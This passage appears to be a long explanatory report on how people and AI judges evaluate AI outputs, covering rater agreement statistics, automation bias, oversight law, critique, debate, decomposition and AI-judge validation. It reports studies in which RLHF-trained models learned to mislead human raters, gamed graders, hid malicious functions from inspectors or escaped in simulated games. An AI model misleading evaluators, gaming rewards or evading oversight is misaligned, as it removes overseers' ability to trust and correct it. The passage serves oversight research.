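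A high percentage of matching answers doesn't always mean strong agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), at least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92% of 336 multiple-choice questions about cancer research papers. But at least two of three people guessing at random would agree every time with two options, and more than 60% of the time with four. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.34 for these experts. The researchers argued that one dissenting answer affects alpha too strongly when there are only three raters, and used another measure for their main comparison.

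A related statistic for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judging whether answers were correct agreed 80% to 89% of the time, with kappas between 0.56 and 0.66. Kappa is lower than raw agreement because it corrects for chance. For example, if two physicians each mark 85% of answers as incorrect, they will agree on about 75% of answers by chance, so 89% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.57. The physicians in the study agreed much less about how difficult the questions were, with an alpha of 0.21.

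A panel can agree strongly and still be wrong. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) makes this point about four AI judges, and it applies equally to people. Ten experts may agree because they all made the same mistake.

### What ten raters are worth

Suppose K raters score an answer, and each score differs from the true value by an error with variance σ². If the errors are unrelated, the variance of the average is σ²/K, so doubling the panel halves it. If each pair of errors has a correlation of r, the variance is

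σ² × (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

A panel of n raters with unrelated errors would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent raters that the real panel is worth:

n = K / (1 + (K − 1)r)

The same correction reduced 3,000 similar test prompts to about 880. As K grows, n approaches but never exceeds 1/r.

| Correlation between errors | 3 raters | 10 raters | 30 raters | Upper limit |
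|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

When raters' errors correlate at 0.3, ten raters are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and hiring 20 more adds only 0.4. Finding ten raters whose errors correlate at 0.1 would help much more, because they are equivalent to 5.3 independent raters.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI judges deciding whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

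Kohli also estimated that ten human raters would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the same kind of task, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This probably overstates how independent human raters are, because the estimate treats them as interchangeable and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. If most of those people made the same mistake, the key counted it as correct.

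The formula applies when a panel averages its scores, and roughly when it votes. Panels can do better when searching for faults, because only one person has to find a fault if others can confirm it. In Litvak's test, the best AI reviewer found 71 of the 100 planted errors, while all the reviewers together found 93. Similarly, at least one of Kohli's judges was right on 95% of the items, but the majority was right on only 72%. A colleague can confirm an arithmetic error by redoing the sum, but it's much harder to confirm that a lone dissenter on a borderline judgement is right. Combining reviewers' findings also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

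Correlation also weakens a second check on the same decision. If each of two reviewers misses a share m of wrong decisions, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m)

In the earlier example, a system made 1,000 wrong decisions a day and the operator would tolerate 50 getting through. If two reviewers check each decision and each misses 20% of the wrong ones, 40 get through when their misses are unrelated, and 88 when their misses have a correlation of 0.3. Doubling the staff to 1,667 therefore keeps the operator within its limit only if the correlation is below about 0.06.

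### Where shared errors come from

People who learned the same theories tend to share blind spots. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence. Consulting more physicists would not have corrected the error, which persisted until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity.

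AI systems can also create shared errors by producing work that persuades almost everyone. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two small models. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to rate highly. In one task, 35 readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for that answer. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers knew which answers were correct and paid more for correct judgements.

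People approved more of the models' work after RLHF, but the work was barely more accurate. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers. Training used predicted human ratings, based either on judgements of similar answers ("specific") or on ordinary chatbot users' preferences ("general").

| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF | Raters whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
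| Reading, specific | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Reading, general | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

Because most raters got worse, a larger panel would not have solved the problem and could have made it worse. If each of 11 raters independently approved a wrong answer with the probability in the "general" row, a majority would approve it about 41% of the time before RLHF and about 92% of the time after.

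Some of the programs the model wrote after RLHF passed every test the students wrote but were still wrong. They were harder to read, which made the students rely more on their tests. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain the students' errors.

These results come from small, old models and from raters working quickly. A specialist with a few hours might have caught many of the errors. But Wen and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers instead of imitated human approval, and those models misled people far less. This suggests that training on fallible approval was the main reason the other models misled people.

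Later work has found similar effects. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. But all four kinds of misleading language measured also became more common, including empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which bias in people's preferences carries over into the trained model's behaviour.

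Reviewers who use the same AI tool may also share its errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists scored 81% and 25%, and inexperienced ones scored 80% and 20%.

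If three moderately experienced radiologists see the same wrong suggestion, the chance that at least two of them are right is about 15%, compared with about 91% when the suggestion is correct. A human check may therefore give little protection when the tool is wrong. The figures do not show that the tool would make radiologists worse overall, because the experiment did not measure how well they would have done without any suggestion, and a product in real use would probably be wrong less often than in the experiment, where it was wrong in 12 cases out of 40.

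### People who approve AI decisions

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

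These provisions cover much of what makes an evaluator qualified, but they set no minimum detection rate. The two-person rule helps less if both people see the same blurred image and the same high confidence score.

Human reviewers can become less accurate when the AI is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice helped greatly but incorrect advice pushed accuracy well below its usual level. Explanations from the AI do not reliably prevent this. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* cites a randomised study in which a biased model made clinicians less accurate and explanations did not fully correct the problem.

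People can also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76%, and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone reported a similar pattern in their 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies. Combining people with AI reduced performance mainly in tasks that required a decision. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As AI systems improve, reviewers may therefore worsen more decisions. An operator might still keep a reviewer who lowers average accuracy by adding a few minor errors, if that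 person reliably prevents a disastrous decision.

In a 2022 study of 41 policies on human oversight, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued more broadly that people generally cannot do the job these policies assign to them. In his view, requiring oversight then makes a flawed system seem safe to adopt and shifts the blame for its errors onto the person who approved them. He proposed requiring agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

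### Can better conditions make oversight work?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these experiments mostly test people with little preparation, and that people with better training, more time and real authority to refuse might do much better.

The evidence on training is mixed. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced ones. In a breast-imaging simulation with 20 trainee doctors, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that those further along in their training had about a tenth of the odds of showing automation bias, but says larger studies are needed to confirm this. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that language models help physicians more when the physicians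 have also been trained to use AI. But an employer cannot provide years of professional experience in a short course.

Short courses for peer reviewers have a poor record. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training, mentoring and feedback did not improve their reports, although the estimate was imprecise. A more specific task may be easier to teach. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers who had training and an online checklist were better than the journals' usual process at spotting inadequately reported trials. They knew from the checklist what to look for, but a checklist is harder to write when a new model makes new kinds of mistake. Bowkis and colleagues expect carefully selecting and training judges will help with AI-generated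 safety research but probably won't be enough.

More time should help when reviewers can use it to check the evidence, and an operator can give them more time by sending them fewer cases. In *READY or Not*, two AI agents audited patient records with almost equal accuracy (72.8% and 72.5%). To reach 76% reliability, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. With the second agent, the same staff could spend about a third longer on each case they reviewed.

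Evaluators need the authority to refuse. The experts who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off voiced their doubts but could not stop the release. Authority alone is not sufficient, though, because the radiologists in Dratsch's study were free to reject every suggestion and still followed many of the wrong ones.

Employers could also have reviewers assess each case themselves before they see the AI's recommendation. The sepsis paper recommends this for clinicians, along with practice on recommendations that are deliberately wrong. Assessing cases independently first should also reduce the correlation between reviewers who use the same tool, provided they don't abandon their own assessments when they see the recommendation.

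An operator could meet much of Green's demand by running such an exercise with its own staff. It could plant 100 wrong recommendations among several hundred correct ones, without telling reviewers which are wrong, and count how many of the 100 they approve. If a bank's loan officers did no better than the very experienced radiologists, they would approve about 55. The bank could then test whether longer reviews or an independent first assessment lowered that number. It would need to repeat the test when a new model started making different mistakes.

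## How far can AI assistance stretch an evaluator's time?

The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a machine's suggestion and had to accept or reject it. Scalable oversight methods are meant to give reviewers something more useful, such as a list of faults, a smaller question or the strongest argument against an answer. If that works, one evaluator could do the job of several.

Some AI work is beyond reviewers only because there is so much of it. An engineer could find the flaw in 5,000 lines of code by studying them for a week, but an agent may write that much in an afternoon. Assistance can save time here, and an employer can measure the saving by comparing quick assisted reviews with slow unaided ones. Other work, such as a proof built on ideas that no person has learned, is beyond every available reviewer however long they have. Assistance would then have to enable people to make judgements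 they could not make unaided. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) prefer the name "amplified oversight" for this aim, because "scalable oversight" can also mean covering a large number of outputs.

It is hard to test whether AI assistance lets expert reviewers judge answers they couldn't judge alone, because nobody has the correct verdicts to mark them against. Researchers work around this with sandwiching, which Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-experts judge difficult answers with a model's help, and experts supply the correct verdicts for marking. This can show that the help brings non-experts' judgments closer to those of experts, but not that it would let experts judge answers beyond their current ability.

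### Critique

In critique, a model called a critic lists possible faults in an output, and a person judges the output. The person still gives one verdict per output, so any time saved comes from a shorter search for faults. Suppose a reviewer needs 30 minutes to find a bug in a program, but only five to check a critic's complaint that the program crashes on an empty file. The reviewer has to be good at confirming or dismissing specific complaints, and has to keep in mind that the critic may have missed something. Critics also report faults that don't exist. Checking five of these would take another 25 minutes and cancel the saving.

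OpenAI's 2024 study of a model called CriticGPT is a well-known early test. According to Jain and colleagues' summary, the model outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps a judge. They used weaker AI models as judges instead of people, and each judge had to decide whether a solution to a programming or logic problem was correct. In three of five model pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, compared with hearing only the solution's author defend it. The score weighted correct and incorrect solutions equally, and most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer incorrect ones.

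The other two pairings gained nothing. In both, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Letting the author and critic reply to each other made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but an employer can easily compare a critic with its own reviewers on cases with known answers. If the critic does no better than the reviewers, it is unlikely to help them.

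### When help becomes over-reliance

Jain and colleagues studied raters who judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The researchers already had careful verdicts on all 1,918 sentences. They also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, quoted sources, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) described this as a kind of sandwich, with ordinary raters below the AI and expert fact-checkers above it.

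The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a vote among several raters. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as a measure of its confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human vote. Using the human vote on those 280 sentences and the fact-checker's verdict on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

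The researchers then showed separate groups of raters different information. Showing only search results and quotations from sources raised individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. Nothing else they tested gave a significant improvement. Raters who also saw the machine's reasoning and verdict scored about 86% when the machine was right, compared with 71% for unaided raters, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also misled people, although a verdict alone had no clear effect. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations scored 79% when the machine was right and did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

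When several people voted with the help of quotations, the combined system reached 91.3%. Practice may explain part of that gain, because raters from earlier rounds could return. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer helped these more practised raters, and the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help. An employer would therefore have to keep testing whether its AI assistance still helped as its staff improved.

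The study focused on accuracy, but its hourly rates allow a rough estimate of time saved. Having an average of 5.5 people rate each of the 1,918 sentences would take about 420 hours at the first round's pace of 25 ratings an hour. If people rated only the 280 uncertain sentences (15%) and left the rest to the machine, the work would take about 100 hours, a quarter of the time, even though raters managed only about 15 ratings an hour on harder material.

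It also leaves most of the remaining errors among the sentences that people no longer rated. The reported accuracies imply that the machine misjudged about 125 of those 1,638 sentences, roughly three-quarters of the combined system's errors. An employer would still have to check a random sample of the machine's confident verdicts, as with traffic that a monitor has not flagged.

### Decomposition

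Decomposition splits a task into parts small enough for people to judge. A report with 200 factual claims becomes 200 short checks, and someone who could not assess the whole report may be able to do every check. Decomposition does not save time on its own, because 200 checks at three minutes each take ten hours. To save time, people have to check only a sample, or a model has to pick out the most important parts for them to check.

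Reviewers must judge each part accurately, and someone must also judge whether the parts add up to the whole. If a conclusion depends on 20 steps and reviewers judge each step correctly 95% of the time, they will judge all 20 correctly only 36% of the time. A report can also mislead by leaving something out, which a check of its individual claims would miss.

An experiment in *Confirmation bias* tested a mild form of decomposition. In it, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they saw an answer from a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also had a list of smaller questions to investigate, written by the same model. For a Lojban translation, the list suggested looking up the words that the two possible answers used for "cry".

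People with the list were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. At 20 minutes a question, the research would have taken about 1,700 hours, and accepting every answer without reading it would have been slightly more accurate. People also became more confident in the model's wrong answers after doing the research. When the model was wrong, experts thought that at least one question on the list would point towards the right answer, but often fewer than half of the questions would, so the freelancers still had to work out which ones mattered.

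### Debate

In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a person decides which is right. Each model chooses which part of its opponent's case to examine. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Each debate still needs one verdict from a human judge, who has to be good at following an argument, noticing unanswered objections, and resisting a confident style.

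Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge would need to read in an idealised case. Suppose the answer comes from a computation with s simple steps. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. Her opponent, Bob, points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the result of that step and the two inputs to it, then checks whether the result follows. If Alice's final answer is false, at least one of her steps must be wrong, so Bob can find it. If all her steps are right, he has nothing to point to. The judge reads at most

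log₂ s + 3

bits, where a bit is a single yes-or-no digit. For a million steps that is about 23 bits, and for a billion it is 33. Making the task a thousand times larger adds only ten bits to the judge's reading.

This requires every step to have a definite right answer and Bob never to overlook a bad one, conditions that real work rarely meets. Bits are also a poor measure of an expert's time, since deciding whether one step in a biological argument holds might take a week. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) makes a similar simplification by treating human judgement as an oracle that answers yes or no to any question. It counts the debate's queries to the oracle but does not account for how long a person would take to answer or how often they would be wrong.

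In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on people. For one question, judges had to decide whether US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s focused on exploratory research or limited an existing market. The second answer is correct.

Suppose a judge believes that supersonic airliners never existed. She chooses exploratory research and rates her confidence at 60 out of 100. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then argue for three rounds, with up to 100 words each per round. Neither can see what the other has written until the round is over. The exchange might go like this:

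- In round one, the debater with the true answer says that the US banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973. The other says that the US cancelled its own supersonic airliner in 1971, so there was only research to support. Both facts are correct.
- In round two, the first debater replies that Britain and France carried on, and that their Concorde carried paying passengers. The second replies that Concorde was only ever an experiment.
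- In round three, the first debater asks why airlines sold tickets for an experiment for 27 years. The second repeats that the US had cancelled its own aircraft.

The judge has to notice that the cancelled aircraft was not the only one and that nobody has explained the tickets, which doesn't require knowing the history of aviation. She switches to the other statement and rates her confidence again, and the researchers record a corrected answer. Reading all 600 words would take her about three minutes. In another version of the experiment, the researchers finished with a related question, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. The judge's answer showed whether the debate had changed her wider belief.

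### How well people judge debates

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people, each of whom judged a question outside their expertise. About half started with a false belief about the general topic. The comparison group used a method called consultancy, in which people questioned a single model that the researchers had told to argue for one of the answers. The votes in the table come from a reanalysis of the debate results.

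| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from both kinds of vote were statistically significant, but the result for related questions was not. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but 57.6% is a low score for an overseer when guessing would score 50%. The percentages for single judges are consistent with a group of 92 people, which is too small to show that their final accuracy was better than guessing. Judges who rated their confidence at 85 or more after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judges were that confident. An employer who used only those verdicts would pay for between three and four judgements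 for each one used.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. In the DeepMind study, raters who saw two opposing write-ups did about as well as raters with no help.

Older experiments suggest a reason for the difference. Debate helped in Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), where debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, so the judge gained facts as well as arguments. Elasky and colleagues note that the benefit shrinks when the judge can see the same material as the debaters. Debaters who know much more about aviation than the judge are in a similar position to debaters with a hidden text, while a rater who can search the web has less to gain from debate.

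People who already know some of the answers can also make a method look better than it is. Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone, and they thought careful questioning of the model had contributed. *Confirmation bias* reanalysed their data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Many may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the others, which works only while people know things the model does not.

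The researchers then ran their own experiment, giving 192 people questions that laypeople would find hard. Participants scored about 55% unaided and 71% after talking to a model, taking a median of about seven minutes per question. The model alone scored 75%. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but did not improve overall accuracy. Some people caught the model's errors by getting it to contradict itself, which would work less well against a model that is consistently wrong.

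In 2019, Irving and Askell cited human bias as a reason to doubt whether truthful arguments would win. The problem may get worse when developers train models to win debates. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that when a weaker AI graded a model during training, debate made the model less likely to earn high marks without doing the task properly. But the paper predicts that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. It also cautions that people overseeing a far more capable system might fail in ways that the AI judge did not.

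### What happens as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well oversight works when the system is more capable than its overseer. They treated oversight as a game and borrowed the Elo ratings that chess players use. If the overseer has a rating of O at the game and the system has a rating of S, the overseer wins with probability

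1 / (1 + 10^((S − O) / 400))

Equal players each win half the time. An overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

A model's skill at a particular game rises with its general ability only within a certain range. Below that range the model cannot play at all, and above it extra ability brings no advantage, as when two perfect players always draw at noughts and crosses. The researchers assumed that skill rises in a straight line within the range. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

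AI models played both sides in four games: debate, hiding a malicious function in a program while an inspector looks for it, Mafia (in which players try to identify a secret killer), and a simulated escape from an AI company. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing, which is encouraging for overseers. In the malicious-function game, ability helped attackers more than inspectors. Stronger attackers wrote functions that worked more often, but they did not hide them better.

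The researchers also considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so five steps that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 59% of the time. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more chances to fail. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the escape game. Success became less likely as the system grew stronger.

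These are simplified games between AI models, so they do not show how many hours a person would need. But people also have to review more cases when they catch a smaller share of failures. Reviewers who spot half of all failures must check 6,000 cases without finding one to rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. If they spotted only a tenth, they would need to check 30,000, which would take 5,000 hours.

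### Specialists who only rule answers out

Under partitioned supervision, no evaluator needs to understand the whole question. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama consider questions with K possible answers, each from a different field. For each question, they choose one field at random and ask a specialist in it whether that field's answer is correct. If a cardiologist, for example, says yes, the researchers have the correct answer, and if she says no, they have ruled out one option.

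Take all the questions on which the specialist said no, and let q be the share of them on which the AI system avoided the ruled-out option. The system's accuracy is then

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options and a q of 90%, accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. Accuracy is lower than q because a wrong answer also differs from the ruled-out option two times in three.

A "no" provides less information than a full answer, so the researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many "no" answers as full answers for the same precision. The multiplier is about 3.9 in this example, which has four options, and would be 12.4 with ten. With four options, the method therefore saves time if ruling out one answer takes less than about a quarter of the time needed to find the right one. That is likely for a case that would otherwise need a long meeting between several hospital departments. Yin and colleagues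 report accurate estimates on medical and financial benchmarks.

The formula assumes the specialists are always right. If they wrongly rejected the correct answer one time in ten, the 70% in the example would come out as about 64%. The method also measures only average accuracy over many questions with listed options. A hospital can't use it to check whether a particular diagnosis is right, and it doesn't work for a research report written by an AI agent, which has no listed options to rule out.

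### Can every question become an easy one?

Bowkis and colleagues object that, for the hardest work, some of the smaller questions will remain judgements on which experts disagree. In their example, a safety assessment relies on an experiment with a deliberately flawed model, and someone has to decide how much can be inferred from that experiment about whether a more capable model is secretly working against its developers. Splitting the question further may never produce a fact a reviewer can look up, and a wrong judgement could invalidate the whole assessment.

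Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting a task is still useful if people can judge each part more easily than the whole, but they regard it as an open question how often this is true of AI safety research. The parts may have to be much easier to judge. Suppose experts would judge a whole assessment correctly 70% of the time. If they split it into five parts, judge each correctly 90% of the time and need all five to be right, they will succeed only 59% of the time. They would need about 93% accuracy on each part to match their original accuracy.

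Debate could improve on this, because the judge would decide only the part in dispute. If the debaters settled the other four correctly, the judge's accuracy would be 90%. But if both debaters accepted the same bad judgement, nobody would ask the judge about it.

Another reply is to put each difficult question to several experts. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) analyses debates in which the protocol repeatedly consults a source of judgement that can give different answers to the same question. This works when experts' errors are random, but not when they share the same mistake. Letting experts discuss the question may not help much either. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, group discussion after a debate barely changed accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Those judges were laypeople who talked for no more than ten minutes, so experts with more time might do better.

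Splitting a task also creates the job of combining the results. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing that a model is dangerous. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. If there is also a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and would therefore miss the danger, the chance rises to about 10%. A reviewer could check every study, find no mistakes, and still be far too confident that the model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods, including debate, don't handle this problem satisfactorily.

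One proposal is to have an AI agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, then test whether another agent can predict the original conclusions from those studies. People would have less to read and combine, but they would depend on the first agent to keep what mattered.

Researchers can test whether splitting a problem into parts helps reviewers by using problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose tasks that are easy for experts but hard for other people, and research problems that scientists solved after the model's training cutoff. A developer could give one group of reviewers the whole problem and another group the parts, then compare the groups' accuracy and hours.

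## When can an AI judge replace human raters?

Critique, decomposition and debate all leave the verdict to a person. Having an AI judge give the verdict saves far more time, because nobody has to read most of the answers. A training run might need a million verdicts, which at ten minutes each would take people about 167,000 hours, or 111 working years. But it is hard to know whether the judge's verdicts are close enough to those of qualified people.

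### From hired raters to written rubrics

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that it described in 2022. They wrote sample answers and ranked the model's attempts. OpenAI then trained another model to predict their rankings and score far more answers than 40 people could read. Later that year, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which researchers wrote a list of principles and a model chose whichever of two answers followed them better. The model's choices replaced human rankings of harmlessness, but people still ranked answers for helpfulness.

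In 2025 and 2026, researchers often gave the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for one question. A rubric for a question about chest pain might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance and deduct points for recommending a night's sleep. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the points.

People still decide what the rubric should reward, although models now do much of the drafting. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 medical conversations and about 1,000 criteria from HealthBench for use in Japan. GPT-5.5 drafted each criterion, and a specialist physician could accept the draft, keep a plain translation, rewrite the criterion or delete it. Specialists accepted 80.7% of the drafts and rewrote only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. Two other physicians then reviewed each case without knowing which text came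 from the model, and both approved 93.6% of the criteria. The drafting task was easier than these figures suggest, because physicians had already written the original criteria. The specialists may also have accepted some drafts because they saw them before thinking of their own wording.

Mistakes in a rubric carry over into every verdict. In one case, replacing a foreign cough syrup with a Japanese one without changing the rest of the criterion would have penalised an accurate statement about the Japanese product's ingredients. Many verdicts can be wrong even when the ranking of models is stable. Hisada and colleagues compared their rubrics with a machine translation across 18 models. The two versions ranked the models similarly, but verdicts changed on 17.7% of the criteria that differed, compared with 7.3% from regrading alone.

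*Reverse Supervision at Scale* (Makrehchi, 2025) gives a more general reason why some human input is necessary. Suppose a developer has a few graded answers and 100 ungraded ones. The developer could try every combination of pass and fail for the 100, train a model on each, and keep the model that did best on the graded answers. But there are 2^100 combinations, about 10^30, so even a computer a million times faster would not make this practical. The argument only rules out a blind search, and an AI judge has already learned a great deal from human writing. Makrehchi accepts that models can extend a small set of human labels to many more cases. People would still have to set the objective, provide the first examples and watch for drift.

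### Testing a judge against the people it would replace

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for deciding whether a model can replace human raters. Suppose three physicians and an AI judge each pass or fail the same 100 answers. The test works as follows:

1. Leave out one physician, Dr A, and use the other two as the standard.
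2. For each answer, compare how many of those two agree with Dr A and how many agree with the judge. Suppose the judge does better on 12 answers, Dr A does better on 18, and they tie on 70.
3. Count the ties in favour of both. The judge then does at least as well as Dr A on 82% of answers, and Dr A does at least as well as the judge on 88%.
4. Subtract an allowance from Dr A's figure, because a physician costs more than a model. With an allowance of 20 percentage points, 88% becomes 68%.
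5. Check whether the judge's 82% is significantly higher than 68%. In this example it is, so the judge beats Dr A.
6. Repeat this for the other two physicians, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the physicians, which here means two of the three.

The judge beat Dr A in this example even though Dr A agreed with the other physicians more often. With an allowance of 10 points, the judge would not have won. Passing the test therefore means the judge is good enough to justify the saving, but not necessarily as good as a physician.

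Calderon and colleagues suggest allowances of 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled raters and 10 for crowd workers. This makes the test most lenient for expert work, where a wrong verdict may do the most harm. But they also say that the allowance should reflect how serious mistakes would be, and that users can require the judge to beat more than half of the raters when the stakes are high.

They recommend at least three human raters. They tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. With a 20-point allowance, the best model usually began to pass with fewer than 100 items, and with fewer than 50 in half of the datasets. A 10-point allowance typically required 100 to 150 items. Three people each rating 50 to 150 items would give 150 to 450 verdicts, which would take 25 to 75 hours in total at ten minutes per verdict.

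On three datasets, the best model failed however many items the researchers used:

- LGBTeen, in which raters assess the emotional support that chatbots offer queer young people;
- MT-Bench, in which they compare two chatbot conversations;
- SummEval, in which they score summaries for qualities such as coherence.

These were also the only three datasets with expert raters. The judges had the most trouble replacing experts, even with the largest allowance. But some failures depended on the set-up. GPT-4o passed on LGBTeen when the researchers used the full dataset, and two models passed on SummEval after seeing four marked examples. No model passed on MT-Bench. All six models are now old, so current ones may do better.

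An AI judge can also be good at one part of a job and bad at another. When models scored images of skin lesions, they passed the test for colour features but struggled with shape. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend testing a judge on each part separately.

The test can pass a poor judge when faults are rare. Experts gave 89% of the summaries in SummEval the top mark for consistency. A small model called Mistral also gave mostly top marks, and it passed on consistency although its scores across the whole dataset barely correlated with the experts'. A safety judge that approved almost everything might look reliable if most answers were safe. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight. A developer could also plant faulty answers, as it would to test a human reviewer.

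Finally, the standard depends on the quality of the raters who set it. If all three physicians accept the same persuasive mistake, a judge that also accepts it will score well. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose weak raters to make a model look good. They ask users to report who the raters were and how well they agreed.

### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

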